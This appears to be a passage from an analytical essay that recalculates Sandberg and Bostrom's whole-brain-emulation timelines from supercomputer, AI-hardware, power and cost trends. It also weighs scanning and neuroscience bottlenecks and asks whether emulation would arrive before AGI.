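The commodity column does follow its formula, and the only one of its dates that has passed was about right. In that column, $1 million buys 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023, or 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar. At its launch in January 2025, the RTX 5080 provided about 0.9 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar in 64-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 × 10^9 in the 2007 dollars that the roadmap uses. Both figures count only the price of the card.

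Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, human brain emulations should be possible "before mid-century". Correcting the mistake in the supercomputer column moves level 5 from 2033 to 2041, which is still before mid-century. The slowdown in the TOP500 casts more doubt on their conclusion. To reach 10^22 FLOP/s by 2050, supercomputer speeds must double at least every 1.9 years, starting from LineShine's speed.

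### Dates for animal brains

The roadmap also dates emulations of smaller brains by assuming that computation is proportional to the number of synapses. By its figures, a macaque has 14% as many synapses as a human, a cat 3% and a mouse 0.1%. A mouse emulation would therefore need a thousandth of the computation of a human one at the same level of detail, and would arrive 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend or 19 years earlier on the commodity trend.

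Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for two simpler animals are much too early. They put emulation of the honey bee 30 or 51 years before that of a human, and emulation of the sea slug *Aplysia* 36 or 61 years before. One gets those gaps only by dividing the animal's neuron count by 10^14, the number of synapses in a human brain. Dividing by the human brain's 10^11 neurons instead gives 19 or 32 years for the bee, which has 950,000 neurons, and 25 or 43 years for the sea slug, which has 20,000.

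This affects their claim that a bee emulation was feasible in 2008 "at a fairly high scale". If a bee neuron takes as much computation as a human one, a bee emulation at level 5 needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, more than 90 times Roadrunner's speed, while one at level 4 needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, which was feasible. Bee neurons may have fewer synapses than human ones, which would reduce both figures.

### Starting again from LineShine

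A forecast made now should start from the actual record, 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s in November 2026, instead of the trendline's value for that month. Reaching 10^22 takes another 12.15 doublings:

2026.9 + doubling time × 12.15 = crossing date

The table uses three doubling times. The shortest comes from the chart, two years is about the pace of the whole TOP500 list since 2020, and four years is about the pace of the record since 2022.

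| Estimate (FLOP/s) | Doubling every 1.2 years | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 10^22 | 2041 | 2051 | 2075 |
| 10^25 | 2053 | 2071 | 2115 |
| 10^30 | 2073 | 2104 | 2181 |
| 10^43 | 2125 | 2190 | 2354 |

Even if the old pace returned at once, each date would be about four years later than on the trendline. To catch up by 2037, when the trendline reaches 10^22, the record would have to double every ten or eleven months. It did not grow that fast even between 1993 and 1997, when it doubled every 11.5 months.

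The doubling time affects the dates for higher estimates more because more doublings remain. Between the fastest and slowest growth in the table, the date for 10^19 moves by six years, the date for 10^22 by 34 and the date for 10^25 by 62.

Slower growth also means that an error in the estimated demand moves the date further. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a tenfold error to change a date by about five years, but it changes the date by 6.6 years if the doubling time is two years and by 13.3 if it is four. Level 5 needs either 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s, depending on how one reads a unit in the roadmap's table. With slow growth, that difference would affect the date more than the choice between two neighbouring supercomputer generations.

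### Changing the measure of speed

The dates so far use HPL scores. LineShine's score on HPCG, where memory limits speed much as it does in brain models, is a hundredth of its HPL score. With a two-year doubling time, using HPCG moves the date for 10^22 from 2051 to 2064. For a real-time model written like today's programs, 2064 is the better date, because the large brain simulations on Fugaku and LineShine ran close to those machines' HPCG scores.

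That date still assumes that HPCG scores double every two years. LineShine's score is only 1.4 times Fugaku's score from 2020, which implies a doubling time of about 13 years. At that pace, a machine would not reach 10^22 on HPCG until the 2270s. Two machines are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that memory speed could delay an emulation more than arithmetic speed would.

Measuring speed in 16-bit arithmetic has the opposite effect. Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, has a theoretical peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a ninth of 10^22. With the same two-year doubling time, the trend would reach 10^22 in 2033. But AI supercomputers have grown much faster. Pilz and colleagues found that their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would move the date to spring 2029. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every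 seven months, which would move it to late 2028.

The starting value has little effect on the date here. The figure of 1.1 × 10^21 is based on 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026. Starting from the higher number makes the 2029 date about three months earlier.

The dates depend much more on how much of that speed a program can use. CerebroSim, the whole-brain model on LineShine, sustained 1.1% of the peak speed of the processors it used. A program that sustained the same share on AI hardware would run at about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s on Colossus 2 and would not reach 10^22 until 2034, even if AI machines kept getting 2.5 times faster each year.

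The mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP gives an intermediate date of 2045, assuming the top score doubles every two years from El Capitan's 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the highest in TOP500 (2026).

### Changing the budget

Ten times the money buys roughly ten times the speed, if the extra processors can work together efficiently. At a two-year doubling time, that brings a date forward by 6.6 years. Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, cost an estimated $7 billion, about twelve times as much as El Capitan. If LineShine cost about as much as El Capitan, a similar machine with Colossus's budget would reach 10^22 FLOP/s in 2044 instead of 2051. A $1 million machine would reach that speed in 2069, close to the roadmap's commodity date of 2068.

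Prices differ so much between types of computer that a budget alone doesn't determine the speed it can buy. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found prices from $48 to $496 for 10^9 FLOP/s, and they expected custom-built hardware to be at least ten to a hundred times cheaper. They also mentioned a debate over whether consumer graphics processors cost as little as $0.20 for the same speed. That price would be nearly 500 times lower than Roadrunner's, which would save ten years on their supercomputer trend.

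The effect is still visible in current prices. Enough RTX 5080 cards to reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic cost about $18 million. At the advertised speed for 4-bit arithmetic, enough cards to reach the same rate cost about $560,000, which is within the roadmap's $1 million. These totals leave out the rest of the computer, and a model that stored each number in four bits would be very coarse.

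The speed of AI supercomputers grows by 2.5 times a year, which already includes spending growth of 1.9 times a year. A forecast that adds spending growth separately would count it twice. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives an improvement in speed per dollar of about 1.3 times a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. If AI companies stopped raising their budgets now, their supercomputers would reach 10^22 at 16-bit precision in about 2034 instead of 2029, and 10^25 in about 2060 instead of 2036.

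Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation shows how much spending the earlier dates require. If all the trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will run at 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, contain two million chips and have a hardware cost of $200 billion. They think one project could plausibly raise that much, since Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. A brain emulation project would have to compete for such a machine with companies that expect to earn money from it.

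### Running slower than life

An emulation that runs a thousand times slower than real time needs a thousandth of the computing speed, which moves the date for the 10^22 estimate from 2051 to 2031. Sandberg and Bostrom also divide the computing speed needed for the simulated surroundings by the slowdown, since the surroundings can slow down along with the brain.

Based on its HPL score, LineShine could already run a level 5 model about 4,550 times slower than real time. Each simulated second would take 76 minutes, and each simulated day would take twelve and a half years. At level 6, one simulated second would take 53 days, about as long as it took to simulate one second of Izhikevich's much simpler network on 27 processors in 2005.

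Such speeds may be enough to test whether a model responds correctly to a brief stimulus, but they are too slow to test whether it can learn and form lasting memories. Even at a thousandth of real time, one simulated day takes 2.7 years. Relaxing the speed requirement therefore brings forward the date of a first experiment more than the date of a useful emulation.

### Which inputs move the date most

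The comparison below starts from a real-time level 5 model, a two-year doubling time, LineShine's HPL score and a budget of about $600 million. These assumptions give a date of 2051. Each row changes only one of them.

| Input | Range | Dates | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Level 4 to level 6 | 2022 to 2071 | 49 |
| Doubling time | 1.2 to 4 years | 2041 to 2075 | 34 |
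| Measure of speed | 16-bit peak to HPCG | 2033 to 2064 | 31 |
| Budget | $7 billion to $1 million | 2044 to 2069 | 25 |
| Speed of the emulation | A thousandth of real time to real time | 2031 to 2051 | 20 |
| Level 5 demand | 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP/s | 2044 to 2051 | 7 |
| Starting machine | LineShine or El Capitan | Both 2051 | Less than 1 |

The order of the factors depends partly on the range chosen for each. Allowing the emulation to run a million times slower than real time could move "speed of the emulation" to second place. But the level of detail would come first under most reasonable choices, and its range here covers only the three levels that the Oxford workshop favoured. Including levels 3 and 10 would widen the range of dates to 2008–2190.

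The chart shows the uncertainty about the level by drawing a separate line for each one. But it has only one trendline, so it doesn't show that the doubling time and the measure of speed affect the dates almost as much.

Changing several inputs together produces a far wider range of dates. The trend reaches the same 10^22 FLOP/s for real-time emulation as early as 2029, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and the recent growth of AI supercomputers, or as late as 2102, assuming performance measured by HPCG and a doubling time of four years. If level 5 needs only 10^21 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 has already reached it on paper.

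Neither the earliest nor the latest date is a good central estimate. The earliest requires a brain model to use the full peak speed of AI chips, which no large brain simulation has come close to doing. The latest extends four years of slow growth, based mostly on government purchases, over three-quarters of a century. Dates between the 2030s and the 2060s require less extreme assumptions, but there is little basis for choosing a single year in that range.

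### The electricity for 10^22 FLOP/s

A trendline can rise indefinitely, but a computer needs power. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, which works out to 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, a level 5 machine would need:

10^22 / (5.2 × 10^10) = 1.9 × 10^11 watts, or about 190 gigawatts

The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking has about one gigawatt for its computers. A level 5 machine with LineShine's efficiency would need as much power as 185 sites of that size. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost almost $170 billion a year. Level 6 would need about 190 terawatts, roughly ten times as much as humanity uses. Level 9 would need more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

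The lower levels need much less power. The published level 4 estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s would take 19 megawatts at LineShine's efficiency, and 10^19 would take about 190 megawatts, less than a fifth of the largest AI site's power. Power is therefore no obstacle to a spiking model, though it becomes a serious obstacle from level 5 upwards.

Reaching 10^22 FLOP/s with one gigawatt would require 10^13 FLOP/s per watt. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 list, KAIROS, achieves 7.3 × 10^10, so efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 136. At 31% a year, the rate from 2013 to 2023, that would take 18 years, until about 2045. At 4% a year, the rate since 2023, it would take until about 2150.

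A gigawatt supports many more operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2 has about 950 megawatts for its computers, and reaching 10^22 FLOP/s with the same chips would take around 8.6 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues find that AI supercomputers have become 34% more energy-efficient each year. If that continues, a machine this fast could run on one gigawatt in about 2034.

Companies could reach 10^22 sooner by using more power, but Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on further growth. They think a two-gigawatt machine is probably feasible in 2028, but the nine gigawatts in their 2030 extrapolation would equal the output of nine nuclear reactors. Companies may avoid this constraint by spreading the training of one AI model over several sites. That would work poorly for a real-time brain model, because its nodes may have to exchange spikes every millisecond,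 and a signal in an optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres in that time.

Sandberg and Bostrom already had reason to doubt that supercomputers would follow a straight line to level 5. They cite a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, who identified heat as the main obstacle for highly parallel machines and expected computing to end up between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s with the technology he considered. The top of that range is a tenth of the published level 5 demand. The semiconductor industry's plans at the time extended only to 2022, so every supercomputer date from level 5 onwards depended on future inventions.

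Candidate technologies include optical computing, superconducting circuits and reversible logic, which avoids erasing information and so can release less heat. The best reversible designs in 2008 still used about a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy. No machine near the top of the TOP500 uses any of these technologies today.

Arguments based on power consumption can also exaggerate the obstacle. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, and that it would take about 120 years to bring this down to the brain's ten watts. Sandberg calculated that ten terawatts could run 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average energy efficiency of computers then in use, which is higher than most estimates of what the brain does. A machine as efficient as LineShine, scaled up to perform that many floating-point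 operations per second, would need less than eight gigawatts.

Krauss assumed that energy efficiency doubles every three years, and Sandberg objected that the figure was 1.57 years. The best efficiency on the TOP500 doubled about every 2.6 years from 2013 to 2023, which is closer to Krauss's figure. Sandberg's broader and stronger objection is that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". At LineShine's efficiency, meeting the computing demands in the chart would take anything from 19 kilowatts to 1.9 × 10^32 watts.

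*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* similarly argues against the prospect of an AI far more capable than people, on the grounds that its computations would need more energy than civilisation can supply. The paper limits this conclusion to present semiconductor technology and warns that FLOPS may be the wrong measure of a nervous system's activity. That warning applies equally to the 190-gigawatt figure. If a much simpler model of the neuron were enough, the emulation would need fewer operations and therefore less power.

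### Forecasts that don't use the trendline

*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* extrapolated from a completed simulation of 6.04 billion neurons, more than a third of the 16 billion in the human cortex. It estimated that the whole cortex would need a model three times as large, and that adding the cerebellum would bring the total to more than four times the computing resources. It expected machines about 100 times as powerful as the K computer to appear in the 2020s and to be able to simulate the whole brain with spiking neurons.

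A hundred times the K computer's HPL speed is about 10^18 FLOP/s, the same as the published level 4 demand. The agreement is useful because this forecast is based on a working program, whose speed already reflects memory and communication delays, rather than on a count of operations. The forecast has also been fairly accurate. CerebroSim ran a spiking model with 86 billion neurons on LineShine in 2026, although its reported speed doesn't establish that it ran in real time.

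Limited memory could have made the forecast wrong. The K computer's successor was to have more than 150,000 nodes with 32 gigabytes each, or about 4,800 terabytes. That is less than the 8,000 terabytes in the roadmap's level 4 estimate, but enough for a model with 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15.

Neuroscientists expect an actual emulation much later than any of these hardware dates for level 4. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, the median years by which neuroscientists had 50% confidence that someone would have achieved an emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for the human. The human date is rough because respondents had to choose from a short list of years with no option between 2095 and 2125.

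A mouse brain at level 5 needs about 10^19 FLOP/s if it has a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, and a supercomputer would reach that speed in 2031 with a two-year doubling time. The survey's date for the mouse is 2065, 34 years later. A supercomputer would be fast enough for a human brain at level 5 in 2051, and the survey's date for a human is 2125, 74 years later. The respondents did not expect an emulation of the worm until 2045, although a single graphics card could probably simulate its 302 neurons at level 5.

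## What a crossing date says about brain emulation and AI

Supercomputers have been fast enough since June 2022 to run a spiking model of the human brain, according to the roadmap's published figures. Emulating a particular brain would also require scanning it in enough detail, working out from the scan how each neuron and synapse behaves, and checking that the model acts as the brain did. Processor power is one of 20 capabilities that Sandberg and Bostrom list as necessary for an emulation.

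### The scan, the synapses and the tests

Participants in the Oxford workshop agreed that an emulation at levels 4 to 6 would need a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The thinnest axons are 50 nanometres wide or less, so a much coarser image would lose connections. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 × 10^24 cubic nanometres, which gives:

1.4 × 10^24 / (5 × 5 × 50) = 1.1 × 10^21 image points

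*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the speed of the best electron microscopes at 100 to 200 million points per second. At that speed, one microscope would need 180,000 to 360,000 years to scan a human brain. The essay estimates that scanning a brain this way would cost around $100 billion, compared with about $4 billion for expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses. But the lower figure depends on combining fast microscopes with a fine tissue preparation that researchers have so far used only with slow ones. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons expects the first map of a human brain's connections to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, which is roughly 2,400 times smaller than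 a human one.

A map of the connections would still leave out much of what the synapses do. Electron microscope images show shapes, but the different receptor proteins that affect how strongly a synapse acts look the same in them. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that one of the main uncertainties was whether researchers could deduce function from images, and they proposed testing this on a piece of nervous system whose workings were already known. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call this problem unsolved. Expansion microscopy makes it easier, because repeated rounds of staining with antibodies can mark up to about 20 kinds of protein. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of such markers.

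Researchers can also record living neurons and adjust a model until it behaves the same way. The best attempt to record an entire adult nervous system captured about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for a few minutes. In mice, optical methods can measure a million neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements per second. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 1.7 × 10^13 measurements per second, about 860,000 times as many.

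In the 1980s, electrodes sampled about five cells 200 times a second, and the recording rate has since doubled roughly every 2.8 years. At that pace, it would reach the human figure and close this gap around 2080. This crossing date is very uncertain, because today's optical methods cannot resolve single neurons deep inside a large brain, however fast they record.

A model can produce realistic activity for the wrong reasons, so its builders need ways to test it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest growing an artificial network inside a computer, cutting it into virtual slices, and checking whether the reconstruction software recovers the original. Researchers could also train a real snail or insect before scanning it, then check whether the emulation retains what the animal learned. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard criteria for success.

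Tests of memory and learning would be especially demanding. Most current models keep the strengths of their synapses fixed, so they could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at best. To model longer periods, researchers would need to know how synapses change over hours and days. But microscopy that shows synapses in enough detail destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot observe the same synapse twice.

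### What held emulation back in 2008 and in 2025

Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were the most likely limits on emulation. They expected the modelling of neurons to need little beyond the research already under way, but they called for a special effort to infer the properties of neurons and synapses from scans.

Their roadmap also suggested a different bottleneck. Computers had a mass market to pay for their development, while few researchers worked on identifying synapses automatically or extracting functional information from images. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that these specialised areas needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast. This conclusion has held up better than their emphasis on computing power. The fastest supercomputer is about 2,100 times as fast as Roadrunner was in 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues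 estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons has grown only about a hundredfold.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models as "severely data-constrained". Very few datasets combine the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. When researchers have only recordings of activity, many settings of a model often fit them equally well. To choose between these settings, researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

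Extra processor speed would do little to improve simulations of the fruit fly brain. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model that used the measured wiring of all of the fly brain's neurons, about 140,000. The group fed signals for sugar into the model's taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model could not fly or learn. Schons says a consumer gaming computer can run a simple model with this many neurons. Making the Berkeley model behave like a whole fly would require more data.

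The 2008 warning about money for scanning still looks right. Reconstructing the worm's wiring in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. At the recent price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human map to cost about $1 billion.

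Much of the cost comes from people correcting errors made by the software that traces each neuron. This cost may fall quickly, since an AI tool that Google released in 2025 reduces the work by a factor of about 80. Recording activity is harder to automate, and Schons expects that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain impossible in the near term. But he thinks that within three to eight years somebody could produce an accurate model of the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

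### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combined a crossing date with guesses about scanning and neuroscience. Its model draws each uncertain input at random, calculates a result, and repeats this for 100,000 scenarios to find how often each result occurs.

Each scenario starts with a level of detail, drawn from a distribution centred around level 5, which determines how much computation is required. The budget for the computer is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale between $1 million and $1 billion, so half the budgets are below about $32 million. Sandberg projected computing power per dollar by fitting S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, to random resamples of historical data. The hardware date is the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power.

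Large-scale research on scanning begins at a random time within 30 years of 2014. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model also starts from that date, but its standard deviation is 30 years because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to predict. The last step is:

arrival date = the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates

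A crossing date is the earliest an emulation could arrive at a given level of detail, speed and budget. Emulation also requires scanning and neuroscience, so it would arrive later if either wasn't ready by then. For example, if computers were ready in 2045, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2062, emulation would arrive in 2062.

The median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computing power levelled off too soon for emulation to arrive. Including those scenarios moves the median to some year between 2064 and 2080.

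Sandberg also ran the model with an older dataset on the price of computing, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus:

| Result | Main dataset | Nordhaus's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Scenarios in which hardware is never good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
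| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

The last three rows appear to cover only successful scenarios, because the hardware failures in the right-hand column already exceed 32%. If so, switching datasets makes neuroscience the most common cause of delay among those scenarios, but with either dataset, hardware delays or prevents emulation in about two-thirds of all scenarios.

Scanning tends to cause the delay in scenarios where emulation arrives early, and hardware in the latest ones, where computers only just become powerful enough before growth levels off. Sandberg is less consistent about neuroscience. In one place he says that scenarios delayed by neuroscience tend to come earlier than those delayed by hardware, but in his discussion he groups the two as later than those delayed by scanning. The cause of the delay affects how much warning people would have. If hardware were the last obstacle,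 researchers would emulate smaller animals first, but a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, when computers were already fast enough to run many emulations at once.

Sandberg says that readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since most of the inputs are his own guesses. His budget stops at $1 billion and covers the computer but not the scanning, while recent estimates for scanning a human brain run from $4 billion to about $100 billion. He also assumes that neuroscientists will eventually learn to interpret the scans, and brain emulation won't arrive if they can't.

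Schons reaches a somewhat earlier date by a different method. His optimistic estimate is that the first human brain emulation will be achieved by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, if someone first emulates a brain with under a million neurons. But he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer, so his range overlaps with most of Sandberg's. He expects the first emulation to combine data from many people and not to preserve anyone's memories or personality, which is a lower standard than copying a particular brain.

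### Could brain research supply the software for AI?

The argument from computing speed to human-level AI is simpler than the one to brain emulation, because AI doesn't require a scan of a particular person's brain. If a brain needs no more than a certain number of operations per second, a computer that fast could be as intelligent, given the right software. Kurzweil expected the software to come from neuroscience. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that brain scanning and models of brain regions were improving exponentially, and he forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to combine the brain's methods with the speed and memory of computers.

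In 2010 Kurzweil supported this with a calculation from the genome. Its three billion base pairs hold two bits each, or about 750 million bytes in total. He estimated that removing repetition would compress this to 50 million bytes and that about half of those described the brain, so the brain's design would fit into 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected in a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* (2010), that the genome specifies proteins, not a program for a brain. A brain develops from interactions among those proteins, their cells and the surroundings. Someone with the whole sequence would still have to work out these interactions, and the length of the sequence doesn't show how hard that would be.

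Kurzweil replied that Myers had misrepresented him. He said he expected researchers to learn the brain's principles by studying the brain itself, over two decades rather than one, and had not proposed deriving the brain from the genome. He had cited the genome only to show that the brain's design has limited complexity, much of it in patterns that repeat many times, as in the cerebellum.

That fairly answers the charge that he wanted to work out a brain's structure from its DNA, but it doesn't support his timetable, because a short description can take a very long time to understand. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a related objection in 2011, arguing that understanding of the brain does not grow exponentially as computing power does, because each advance reveals more complications. Kurzweil answered with the same point about the limited information in the genome.

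The calculation is also of little use for emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that describing the synapses of one human brain takes about 1.7 × 10^16 bits, or 2 × 10^15 bytes, which is about 85 million times the 25 million bytes in Kurzweil's estimate. Most of the difference must come from development and experience, so emulating a particular adult would still require scanning that person's brain. The calculation is more suggestive for AI, because it leaves open the possibility that a fairly short program could become intelligent by learning.

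### Running a system and training it

Carlsmith's post for Open Philanthropy points out that enough computing power to run an AI system may not be enough to train it, because training means running the system many times and adjusting it according to the results. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, trained on about five million games. A person who played one game an hour without sleeping would need about 570 years to play as many.

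Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI system needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run and 10^9 seconds of experience, or about 32 years, to learn what an adult knows:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

The AI supercomputer Colossus could in theory perform that many operations in 83 minutes. If the system learned less efficiently and needed a million times as much experience, the same computer would take almost 160 years. Both calculations use the same estimate of the brain's computing power and leave out the extra work of adjusting the system. The result depends mostly on how much experience the system needs, and counting neurons and synapses doesn't measure that.

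Newer AI forecasts use estimates of the brain's computing power differently. Moravec and Kurzweil used them to predict the year in which computers would match the brain, and relied on further arguments about the software. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used them, along with other assumptions, to investigate when it would become feasible to train different kinds of AI system. Carlsmith considers this a partial answer to the objection about software, because training turns computation and data into programs that nobody would know how to write directly. But training also requires enough data and the right method, so a crossing date still can't be treated as a date for human-level AI.

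### The record to late 2026

Supercomputers passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011 and 10^18 in 2022, but by November 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, or even a worm's to a standard that researchers accept as faithful. Reaching an estimated speed has therefore not been enough to produce an emulation. This doesn't show that the estimates of the brain's computing power are too low, because nobody can test them on a computer without the data and software for a brain model.

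AI has advanced much in the same period without copying a brain. Large language models are networks that developers train on huge amounts of text. Their simple connected units are partly inspired by neurons, but their wiring isn't copied from any animal. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he calls them brain simulators "in a sense", because they reproduce some human behaviour, though without the brain's architecture.

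Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary does not mention. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Better language models are therefore not evidence that emulation is close.

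Kurzweil was right that faster computers would contribute to more capable AI, since they made larger training runs possible. But most of the software came from training rather than from the models of brain regions that he expected to supply it.

### Would emulation arrive in time to matter for AI?

Some people have hoped that emulation could make advanced AI safer by providing an alternative that starts with human values, or by letting trusted people work as many copies at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulation would probably come too late. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and estimates that emulation would be decades away without AGI.

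Even with very capable AI to help, much of the work would be physical. The essay allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons behave and change, which includes growing neurons in the laboratory. Testing the method on mice would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to follow one another, so together they would take about 7 to 20 months. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up every step, since chemistry and physics limit how fast many steps can go.

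The essay estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million a year if run continuously. An emulation could think up to about five times as fast as a person, but the same amount of thinking would cost tens to hundreds of times more than hiring people, and orders of magnitude more than using AI. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, enough for 27 to 110 emulations by this estimate.

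These figures are rough, and the author relied heavily on the AI system Claude for the calculations. The cost could change substantially if emulations need more or less biological detail than the essay assumes. The conclusion about timing depends more on when AGI arrives. If AI progress stalled for several decades, emulation might come first.
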